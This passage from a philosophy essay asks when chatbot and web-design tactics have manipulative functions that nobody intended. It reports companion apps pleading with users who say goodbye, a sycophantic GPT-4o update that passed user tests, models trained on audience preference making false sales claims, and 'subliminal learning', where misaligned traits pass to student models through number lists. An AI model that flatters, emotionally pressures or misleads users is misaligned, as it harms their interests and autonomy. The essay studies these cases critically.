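*SusBench* (2025) describes an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people. A shop that tested a page saying "only two left" against one without the message could therefore expect the message to increase sales, whether or not it was true.

Companies also test their wording on a large scale. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, Dickinson (2024) describes how they "relentlessly" adjust the language, colour and layout of websites and apps. The news site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for its stories and reshuffled them to get more clicks. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2024) warn in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* that such testing may undermine users' autonomy. In an abstract posted on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer group,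 the legal scholar Tamara Piety makes the broader claim that the persuasion industry tests its tactics in the field by trial and error.

None of this shows that the deceptive designs were unplanned. *Rules Of Engagement* (2022) attributes the development of dark patterns to "conscious efforts" by designers. A designer may write a shaming label on purpose, and the company may then keep it because it did well in a test, so the label's function comes from both the designer's intention and selection. To show that selection alone explains a design, we would need the company's test records and evidence of why its employees proposed each version, and companies have little reason to publish either.

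### Chatbots that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the selection in more detail. It reports an early experiment on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbot characters that play friends, mentors or fictional people. The chatbot used GPT-J, a language model from 2021, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies were engaging. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement.

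The researchers compared reward models by A/B testing them on live users. They first measured conversation length for at least twelve hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, they followed two groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30 per cent. Selection happened at two levels, because the system used a reward model to select replies and the researchers used A/B tests to select the reward model. Nobody had to specify what made a reply engaging at either level.

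Longer conversations aren't evidence of manipulation by themselves, because a funnier chatbot would produce them too. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, but a long conversation doesn't show that the user was captivated. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by studying what companion apps do when users say goodbye.

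They first had a language model play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies to this farewell were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, gave no such replies.

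They then tested these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
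| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" worked, and anger helped explain the extra messages people wrote after all the manipulative replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three quarters of the participants had said again that they wanted to leave. The simplest of Irvine and colleagues' rules would have counted a plea to stay as engaging even if the person answered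 "I'm leaving now".

A tactic's name is an unreliable guide to its function. Guilt did not explain the effect of the plea "I need you", although the plea looks like a guilt trip. Guilt may explain it after months of conversation, when a user has become attached to the chatbot. But if an app had kept the plea only because it made new users stay to argue, the plea's function would not be to cause guilt.

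The study also doesn't show how the apps came to use these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies design for retention, since most of the apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. However, two of their results count against the idea that testing had finely tuned the replies. Hooks that promised "one more thing" kept people longest but made up only 15.5 per cent of the manipulative replies in the audit, less than half the share of replies like "You're leaving already?" Chai, whose engineers had published a method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps. The chatbots may have learned clingy farewells from romantic fiction, or users who created their own characters may have asked for them.

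If companies did select such replies, the length of the test would matter. A test that counted minutes in the current conversation would favour "I need you" over a neutral goodbye, but a test that counted users a month later might not, since the plea made people much more inclined to leave the app for good. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that followed users for two months. As the platform's algorithm learned from their reactions, the algorithm's long-run effects came to outweigh and even reverse the intervention's intended effect, which a standard short test would have missed. Longer tests might remove the most irritating tactics, but they might not remove the promise of "one more thing", which people rated as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but which made them no more inclined to leave the app.

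### How the sycophantic GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI's update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of an A/B test favouring a flattering chatbot. Training on users' ratings had probably already made the model more agreeable. OpenAI says it then gave the updated model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users seemed to like the model. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

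Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

Users' approval thus helped to select the behaviour twice, in training and at launch, so the launch test was a poor check on the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a test based partly on thumbs-up ratings will tend to favour flattery too, instead of exposing the problem. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

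It is less certain that flattery won the test. Users compared whole models, and the update also included more recent data and changes to memory. They may have preferred it for those reasons, in which case the test selected *for* an improvement such as better memory, and the sycophancy was included with it. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately may have made the model sycophantic when combined. To find out whether flattery won, OpenAI would have to test versions that differed only in how much they flattered people.

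The episode also shows how people can interrupt selection. OpenAI removed a version that users had favoured, and said it would block future launches over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a more openly competitive market. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members, who compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

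The trained models usually won more contests against their untrained versions, but they also made more false or harmful statements, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as "silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone.

The headline figures are relative increases, and some of the absolute rates are small. With the second kind of training, Llama won about 55.9 per cent of its sales contests. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 14 per cent, but only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Even if every misrepresenting pitch had won, instead of half of them, this would have added only 1.3 percentage points to Llama's win rate, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by 57 per cent with the first kind of training, while its sales hardly improved.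 On social media, Llama attracted more engagement after training but spread less disinformation.

These results suggest that much of the dishonesty was a by-product, as El and Zou also call it. Vivid, specific pitches may sell better, and a model that writes more specifically may invent more details. Populist rhetoric in the election messages more plausibly had a function, because it was common enough to affect the results. Its share in Qwen's messages rose from 26.7 to about 30 per cent. But to show that training selected it for its effect, the researchers would have to compare how often populist and other messages won.

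People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that the model had become more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

### Selection among firms

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition makes it hard for businesses to avoid exploiting people's weaknesses. If a weakness can be exploited for profit, somebody will eventually do it, just as shoppers looking for the shortest checkout queue soon leave no queue much shorter than the others. An honest firm that passes up the profit may lose business to a competitor that exploits the weakness.

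In this argument, businesspeople look for opportunities, so they may know what they are doing. But competition could have the same effect even if nobody looked for them. Suppose that two photo-storage services differ only in their cancellation screens, and that 5 per cent of each firm's customers click "cancel" every month. The firm with the plain question keeps a fifth of those who click and loses 4 per cent of its customers a month, so the average customer stays for 25 months. The firm with "Delete my memories" keeps 31 per cent of those who click and loses 3.45 per cent of its customers a month, so the average customer stays for about 29 months. The second firm earns about 16 per cent more from each customer and can spend more on advertising. As it grows, other firms may copy its screen without knowing why it works.

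The firms compete for the same customers, so the screen could acquire its function from this competition as well as from tests inside one firm. But firms also differ in their prices, products and luck, so a firm's growth is weak evidence about any one of its tactics. A tactic can spread just because a successful firm happened to use it.

Competition can also discourage manipulation if customers notice it and leave. The companion-app experiments suggest that this works against some tactics but not others, since people turned against the chatbot that pleaded with them but not the one that aroused their curiosity. El and Zou also note that much of the harm from disinformation falls on the public, while the company that spreads it may lose nothing unless a court holds it liable.

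### Wood's institutions and Baron's reply

If nobody in these firms intended to mislead anyone, Allen Wood would say that the market itself, or the institution of advertising, is doing the manipulating. He argues that both encourage people to focus narrowly on their own lives and on the immediate future. Marcia Baron replies that it is a stretch to say an institution manipulates, and that we should say advertisers, or groups of them, do it. Pepp and colleagues, in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, think her reply works better for advertising than for capitalism, whose effects are hard to attribute to any individual or group.

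Whether advertising manipulates people much is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Arrington, who thinks it very seldom does, and Michael Phillips, who collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power. But Wood and Baron could both accept that some advertisements are manipulative and still disagree about who or what the manipulator is.

Baron's reply is convincing when an advertiser chooses a jingle because it will stick in people's heads. It is less convincing for the cancellation screen, where nobody knew that the wording caused a false belief. In another chapter of the same collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon that no individual's intentions explain. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*,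 similarly argue that objections to such influence are stronger when they concern social structures than dealings between two parties.

The functional account supports Wood's view that a practice can be manipulative without anyone intending it, but it doesn't require us to call the whole market a manipulator. We have better reason to attribute manipulative functions to particular tactics that spread in a market. The cancellation screen, for example, beat other screens because it misled people. It is much harder to tell such a story about capitalism. Pepp and colleagues suggest that the market may hide the wider consequences of people's purchases partly because this encourages short-sighted spending, which in turn sustains the market, but they admit that this is a "just-so" story. To support it, one would have to identify the rival arrangements that the market outlasted and show that it outlasted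 them because it hid these consequences.

### When does an unplanned function become an intended one?

Suppose an analyst at the photo service finally asks why the screen works. She interviews customers and learns that they thought the company was about to delete their photos. She tells her team, and they decide to keep the screen because they need the revenue.

From then on, the team intends to mislead customers. The screen retains customers by giving them a false belief, and if the team knows this and keeps the screen in order to retain them, it is using that belief as a means. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife accepts the other passengers' deaths as a side effect, because they do not help him kill her. Customers' annoyance would also be a side effect, since the screen would work just as well without it.

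The screen keeps its earlier function. It first persisted because it won the tests, and it now also persists because the team has chosen to keep using it to mislead people. If the team later designed a new screen to strengthen the false belief, that screen would have an intended function before any test.

A team can learn that a screen misleads customers without intending it to do so. The team might plan to correct the wording but leave it for a few months because the only engineer who can change it is busy. That excuse gets weaker the longer the delay lasts, especially if the team finds time to change screens that lose money.

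A team can also be at fault before it learns why the screen works. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) counts influence as manipulative if someone intends to direct a specific person towards an outcome and either intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden or disregards the fact that it does. A team that wants each customer to stay and never asks how the screen keeps them could meet that definition. It could also meet Baron's, which does not require an intention to mislead. So someone who thinks manipulation needs an intention can still object to the screen because of the team's goal and its lack of care.

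The selected function still matters, because the team has the same goal and is just as careless in the first round, when the winning screen is a harmless reminder, as in the second, when it is a false threat. The two rounds differ in the effect that makes the screen win. Knowledge may also be scattered across a company. One employee may know that customers can download their photos for a year, and another may know which wording keeps the most subscribers, but neither knows both facts. An investigator with the test results and the screens could still put those facts together without establishing what anyone at the company intended.

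## Does a copied, distilled or repurposed model keep a manipulative function?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on human approval until it flatters nearly every customer, then saves its parameters in a file. On another computer, a faulty program fills a file with random digits that, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, match the first file exactly. The accidental chatbot would give customers the same compliments as the trained one and sell them the same products. On the selected-effects theory, only the trained chatbot's flattery would have a function, because only its flattery persisted by pleasing people.

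This is a version of a puzzle about Swampman, a creature the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Swampman forms by chance in a swamp and matches Davidson molecule for molecule. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, agrees with Millikan that the organs of such a chance double have no functions. This sounds wrong, because a doctor would treat a clot in Swampman's heart like a clot in anyone else's.

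The claim that an accidental chatbot's flattery has no function sounds less wrong if we ask what would count as a fault. Suppose the chatbot flatters customers in every language except Portuguese. If a company had trained it, we could find out whether Portuguese speakers had rewarded compliments and whether later damage to the file had removed the habit. Because the accidental chatbot has no such history, we can't determine whether its lack of flattery in Portuguese is a defect. Its flattery could soon acquire a function, though, if a shop tried it against a plainer chatbot and kept it because flattery sold more cameras, just as the wording of a cancellation screen can acquire one.

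Nobody will ever come across such a file, but companies do copy models, train new models to imitate old ones and use old models for new tasks. Each time, the behaviour may stay the same while its connection to the original selection gets weaker.

### What makes a function present now?

On Millikan's theory, a copy inherits the function of whatever it copies. A copy, in her sense, has a feature because the original had it, so that if the original had been different, the copy would have been different too.

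Millikan also allows a thing to derive functions from whatever produced it, as the chameleon's new pattern does. Roloff explains the limits of this idea with the dance a bee performs after finding nectar. The mechanism behind the dance functions to produce a dance that matches the nectar's location, send other bees there and bring the nectar home. The dance derives only the functions that come after its own production, such as sending bees south-east and bringing in nectar. It has these functions even if no bee has ever danced for that spot before.

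Under Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter "modern history" theory of 1994, a trait has a function only if its effects explain why selection has maintained it recently. Artiga and Paternotte, who rely on this theory, concede that there may be no principled way to decide how recent the selection must be.

Dispositional accounts of function ignore history and consider what a thing now tends to do. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait's function is its current contribution to the organism's fitness, a view usually called the propensity account. A chatbot has no offspring, so something else must take the place of fitness, perhaps its tendency to make companies keep and copy it. As Capraru explains, Bence Nanay holds that an artefact has the function of producing an effect if doing so *would* contribute to its users' goals, so a broken corkscrew still has a function.

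On the organizational account, a trait's function is what it does to maintain a larger system that in turn maintains the trait. The heart, for example, keeps alive the body that sustains it. A chatbot doesn't maintain itself, but the camera shop might count as such a system, because flattery brings in money that pays for the computers running the chatbot. Capraru objects that the account fails for the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of mice in ways that help it spread. The change doesn't help to maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together, but its function is plainly to spread the parasite. Flattery similarly changes customers' behaviour without helping to maintain them, so the account gives it a function only if we take the shop as the system.

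Dong and Piccinini prefer the goal-contribution account, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals. Because the contributions must be regular, lucky benefits don't count. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office, headaches don't acquire the function of protecting people from bombs. Dong and Piccinini also allow tools to have functions without any history of selection. For a chatbot, however, we have to decide whose goals matter. A compliment that persuades a customer to buy a camera she can't afford serves the shop owner's goals but works against hers.

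On any of these accounts, flattery has a *manipulative* function now only if it contributes to sales by a defective route. If customers enjoy the compliments but buy cameras only because of the chatbot's good advice, the compliments don't contribute to sales.

### Exact copies and distilled students

A company with many customers runs copies of one model file on many machines. Each copy flatters people because the original did, so on Millikan's theory each inherits the function. Garson's theory should cover the copies too, even though a new copy has not outlasted any rivals. The software repeatedly saves the parameters and moves them between chips even during training, so it would be arbitrary to say that only the copy on the training machine at the end has the function.

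On dispositional accounts, a copy's flattering disposition also has a function while the copy is talking to similar customers, but not while it sits unused on a backup disk, where it contributes nothing to sales. On Millikan's theory, the unused copy's disposition still has a function, just as a fire alarm is for warning of fires even if no fire ever breaks out.

Distillation preserves less than copying a file does. It trains a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher*, often to make a smaller, cheaper version. Suppose the teacher opens 94 per cent of its replies with a compliment, and the student learns to do the same. Nobody reacted to the student's replies during its training. It learned to give compliments because they were common in the teacher's text, so the student's training, considered alone, selected for imitation.

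Inheritance fills this gap, because the student's compliments are copies of compliments that spread because they pleased people. The case for inheritance is stronger here than when a model learns compliments from human writing, since this teacher gives most of its compliments because raters liked them.

Millikan's account of derived functions gives a different result. Its makers gave the distillation program the function of producing a student that matches whichever teacher they choose. The program's further function is probably to provide a chatbot that costs less to run. The student therefore derives the function of serving customers cheaply from the program, and gets the function of flattering them only by copying the teacher.

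### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and used them to train a student that started as the same model as the teacher. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers that preferred other animals, had no such effect.

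Worse traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher to write insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists this teacher wrote. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of harmless teachers. But when the researchers put the numbers from the animal experiments in a model's prompt, without training it on them, the model did not acquire the teacher's preference.

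They also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step, Δ_S, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data at all. The theorem says that

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

This product is positive when the two steps point partly in the same direction. The proof is short if the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about JΔ_T, so the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ_T. Multiplying that by Δ_T gives the squared length of JΔ_T, which can't be negative. The parameters that produce the numbers also affect other answers, so a student that learns to match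 the numbers tends to become more like the teacher in general.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between models that started out the same or behaved very similarly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since found transfer between models that did not share starting parameters, pre-training data, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found the effect without that shortcut.

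Suppose a teacher flatters people because flattery was rewarded with approval, and a student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers begins to flatter people too. The student's own training selected *for* predicting numbers, and flattery was a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. But inheriting a function doesn't require new selection for it. If the student flatters people because the teacher did, its flattery is a copy and has the teacher's manipulative function.

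Such a student might not acquire a copy, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. A flattering teacher might produce a student that is only cheerful, and cheerfulness would not inherit the function of flattery. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls and its student starts naming owls, the student may have acquired the teacher's preference or only a readiness to mention owls. Similarly, a student might start talking about compliments without becoming any more likely to flatter a customer.

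The owl experiments also don't involve a selected function. The teacher model preferred owls because it was instructed to, not because that preference had ever pleased anyone. But the experiments do show that training can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which would otherwise be the hardest part of the argument to believe.

Traits can survive several such steps. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains in which each student became the next one's teacher. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. If flattery lasted in the same way for ten generations, with nobody rating any of the students, it would be hard to say when its function ended under the modern history theory. The flattery would be a relic, like an ostrich's wings if they no longer did anything useful, but we would still have to mention the first raters to explain why it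 was there.

A trait can even appear without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how strongly training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but made it skip some of the numbers, and could change its favourite animal by choosing which ones to skip.

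This new preference has no ancestor to inherit a function from. It has a purpose only because the researchers chose the numbers to produce it. If they had skipped numbers at random and got the same model by luck, the preference would have had no purpose, much like Swampman's traits. That coincidence would be far less extreme than two files being identical by chance.

### New jobs and new instructions

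Suppose the camera shop sells its chatbot to a language school, which fine-tunes it to teach beginners, and it still tells nearly everyone that they have a gift. The habit may simply be left over from the shop because nothing in the new training discouraged it. But flattered learners might overestimate their progress and pay for an advanced course too early, and if the school's training rewarded those sales, the habit has a new manipulative function. It might instead persist because accurate encouragement keeps people practising, which would be a harmless new function.

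The school could find out by fine-tuning two copies of the model and deleting the compliments from one copy's replies before anyone rates them. If both copies then give compliments equally often, the habit is probably left over from earlier training. If compliments survive only in the copy whose raters can see them, the new raters are sustaining the habit, and the school would then need to find out why they like compliments.

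On Millikan's theory, a leftover habit can keep the function it had in the shop. On the modern history theory, the habit would at some point lose that function, since pleasing camera buyers no longer helps to maintain it. Capraru thinks nobody has yet explained how historical theories can allow functions to disappear. Godfrey-Smith's restriction gives the right result for ostriches' wings, but we can't work out from it how many rounds of fine-tuning it takes for a chatbot's habit to lose its function.

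A tactic may also appear only because of a prompt. Suppose an assistant never mentions stock until the shop's manager adds a standing instruction to tell every customer that the camera is about to sell out. Training gave the assistant a general disposition to follow instructions but didn't select this line. That disposition resembles the bee's dancing mechanism, since its function is to produce whatever the current instruction specifies. The line therefore derives a function from the disposition and the instruction together, and it is manipulative because the manager wants to rush customers with a false claim.

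If the manager deletes the instruction, the assistant stops using the line. But if the shop tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one that sells the most cameras, its wording can acquire a manipulative function through selection, even if nobody knows why it works.

Distillation can also turn an instruction into a lasting behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the owl effect by proposing that the instruction to love owls acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the teacher's internal activity. The student learns to produce a similar shift without the instruction. A student distilled from the shop's assistant might therefore keep rushing customers after the manager had deleted the prompt.

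The table compares the verdicts, assuming that the tactic still works on people by a defective route:

| Case | Inheritance (Millikan) | Recent selection (Godfrey-Smith) | Dispositional accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental duplicate | No function | None until a company keeps it for its effect | Function once in use |
| Exact copy | Keeps the function | Keeps it if the selection was recent | Function while in use |
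| Distilled student | Inherits it from the teacher | Inherits it at first, doubtful after many generations | Function while in use |
| Student trained on the teacher's numbers | Inherits it if the trait is a real copy | The same, with the same doubt about later generations | Function while in use |
| Habit left over in a new job | Keeps the old function | Eventually loses it | Only if it helps in the new job |
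| Tactic that a prompt asks for | Derives one from the instruction | Only if selection recently kept the prompt | Function while the prompt is there |

### Functions that come from people's purposes

Chatbots are artefacts, and people make artefacts for reasons. The first zip had the function of fastening clothes before any zip had outsold a rival. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) mentions theories that base an artefact's function on its designers' intentions and others that base it on its users' practices and goals. These theories work well for a zip, but it is less clear that they work for a network whose engineers don't know how it produces its answers.

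*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an argument that the philosopher C. Hurshman made in 2024. Engineers don't write the internal parts of a neural network by hand, and they lack the beliefs about those parts needed to intend them to do anything. Hurshman concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions that come from intentions. Similarly, an engineer who has never noticed a chatbot's habit of flattery can't intend that habit to do anything.

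The conference paper replies that intentions can give components functions indirectly. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, whatever its training rewarded. A component then has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows about it. For example, the ancient Romans made concrete that lasted unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have imagined these plates, but the paper still counts forming them as the minerals' function, because it made the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

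Unlike Cummins's causal roles, deployment functions set a standard. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot is supposed to answer them, so a part that should help with this and doesn't is malfunctioning.

We can test the account on a chatbot whose training rewarded pleasing people but which is deployed to inform them. Suppose a public library uses a copy of the camera shop's chatbot to answer questions about local history. A visitor suggests a theory about the town's name, and the chatbot praises her insight although the records show she is wrong. The praise doesn't help inform her, so it has no deployment function, and the library can reasonably complain that the chatbot isn't doing its job.

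But the library's purpose doesn't explain why the chatbot makes this sort of mistake, since a chatbot that mixed up dates at random would also fail to inform people. Only the chatbot's training history, in which flattery won approval, explains why its errors lean towards whatever the visitor wants to hear.

The manager of the camera shop deploys the chatbot to sell cameras and doesn't know that it flatters customers. If compliments increase sales by making customers overestimate their talent, then misleading them is part of how the chatbot does what the manager wants. The conference paper is about what AI systems represent, not manipulation, but if we treat the habit like a component, the flattery has the function of misleading customers. The manager knows as little about this as the Romans knew about the plates. So an account that starts from people's purposes can also allow manipulative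 functions that nobody intended.

So the same file can have a manipulative function in the shop and not in the library. That seems reasonable, but a system's purpose can be hard to identify. Customers use the shop's chatbot to learn about cameras, and the definition counts use as well as deployment. The chatbot therefore has two functions, selling and informing, and flattery helps with the first but hinders the second. A company might also say that its chatbot is there to inform people while replacing any version that sells too little. To find out what the company uses the chatbot for, we would have to look at which versions it kept and why, which is again a history of selection.

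The conference paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit research on the internals of AI models. Researchers usually want to know how a part helps with the tasks people now use the model for, and the part may have had a different role during training. This is a good reason to use the account in that research, but a weaker one when a model does something that none of its current users want, because the behaviour to be explained then has no deployment function.

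### Explaining a habit and predicting harm

To explain why a chatbot flatters people, we need its history, including the history of any teacher model whose habits it copied. A theory that lets functions be inherited without a time limit is best for tracing where a habit came from, and the modern history theory is best for explaining what keeps it going now. Applied to the same history, the two theories can give different answers about whether a leftover habit still has a function.

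We need a dispositional account to predict what a chatbot will do to its next customer. The trained chatbot and its accidental duplicate would be equally dangerous to the same customers, and further training on the same data, with the same random choices, would change them in the same way. A safety test should therefore not pass the duplicate just because it has no history of selection.

In practice, though, nobody knows everything a model is disposed to do, and its history can help evaluators decide what to look for. Standard tests missed the harmful advice that Williams, Carroll and colleagues' chatbot gave to vulnerable users, but someone who knew how the chatbot had been rewarded would have had a reason to look for it. Cloud and colleagues likewise suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, because a student model can have traits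 that nobody could find by reading its training data.

A model's history also helps predict what a company will make next. If the company deletes a flattering model but trains a replacement on the same kind of approval, the replacement will probably learn to flatter people too. Deleting the accidental chatbot would end the problem permanently, since no process is likely to produce it again.

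## Is a manipulative function enough to make the influence wrong?

An accidental duplicate of a flattering chatbot would cost its customers as much money as the original. But people can lose money without being wronged. If the man who bought the $2,400 camera complains, he might be making any of three claims, each of which needs separate support: that the purchase left him worse off, that someone treated him unjustly, or that someone deserves blame.

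*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes the difference between harm and wrong from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, something harms a person if it sets back his interests, while one person wrongs another by treating him unjustly. An earthquake that collapses a building harms the people inside but can't wrong them, although a builder who did shoddy work can. A program that justifiably picks an employee for redundancy may harm her without wronging her. The reverse also seems possible. If a salesman lies to sell a camera and the customer happens to love it, the lie may have done no harm, but the customer can still object to being lied to.

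Whether an influence wrongs someone is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it. A shop may owe a customer a refund for a false statement that its staff checked carefully and made in good faith. If the customer is entitled to the refund, we can say that the shop wronged him even if no one is to blame.

### The argument from animals

The female *Photuris* firefly seems to show that a manipulative function isn't enough for wrongdoing. Her flash has the function of misleading males, and some of them die as a result, but she does nothing wrong.

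The firefly example differs from the camera case in two ways, though, because the firefly isn't a moral agent and her victim isn't a person. Perhaps nobody can wrong a male firefly by deceiving it, so a better test would combine an animal deceiver with a human victim. Suppose the owner of the dog that whines to go out and play thinks it needs the toilet, gets up in a hurry and hurts his back. The dog has this habit because whining has misled him before. He may be annoyed, but the dog hasn't wronged him.

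Judith Thomson held that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent, so she might have described the injury differently. Jeff McMahan objected that a boulder or a tiger can't violate a right, because no moral constraint applies to it. His objection seems right, and it applies equally to a chatbot that can't recognise moral reasons. But unlike a firefly, a chatbot is trained and sold by people, who can wrong its customers even if the chatbot can't. The function of the chatbot's behaviour may affect whether they do.

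There is also a more general reason to doubt that a manipulative function is enough. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when reasoning with them would fail. For example, a host might put a shy guest at ease by pretending to be nervous too.

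Many philosophers instead think that there is always or nearly always a moral reason not to manipulate people, but that other reasons can outweigh it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Both views allow that deliberate manipulation is sometimes right, so a manipulative function isn't enough to make an influence wrong, all things considered.

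### Disrespect and damage

On one account, manipulation is usually wrong because it treats people as things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator makes the victim's own reasoning serve the manipulator's ends. If a shop manager has a chatbot say "only two left" when there are 340 cameras in stock, he relies on customers to reason sensibly that scarce goods sell out. This account explains why a customer could feel used even if he likes the camera.

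A chatbot without ends of its own can't use anybody in this sense. The training algorithm also doesn't show disrespect when it makes a successful phrase more likely, because it can't show respect either. On this view, if anyone has wronged the customer, it must be someone at the company.

People can also fail to show respect by leaving a decision to a machine. Susienka argues that when someone faces life in prison or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, a person who appreciates what is at stake should make the decision and communicate it. Selling someone a camera isn't that serious, but using a chatbot to talk a patient out of an operation comes closer. The patient's complaint would be against whoever gave the chatbot this role, and it would be just as strong if the chatbot had become persuasive by chance.

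Another explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it damages a person's rational agency, which doesn't require a disrespectful manipulator. Sarah Buss objects that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and even depends on their doing so. That is true of the camera customer, but his false belief about the stock, whatever its cause, still damages his agency by making him worse at getting what he wants. This damage doesn't show that he has a complaint against anyone, though, because he could have done himself the same damage by misreading a sign.

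The view Noggle (2025) defends in *Manipulation* has the same problem. Noggle holds that manipulation is presumptively immoral because it gets someone to make a mistake, which is bad. The worst cases also damage people's well-being and autonomy. His explanation easily covers chatbots, since they can lead people into mistakes as well as salesmen can. But people also make many mistakes without being manipulated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

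*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines concerns about respect and welfare, arguing that manipulation insults people's dignity and replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. The point about knowledge also applies to selected functions, even though no outsider has chosen anything. The customer knows how often he takes pictures and how much money he has. A reward for sales depends on neither, so training can favour replies that make him ignore what he knows. This gives us reason to expect his choice to turn out badly, but not yet to think that someone has wronged him.

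### Klenk's injustice account

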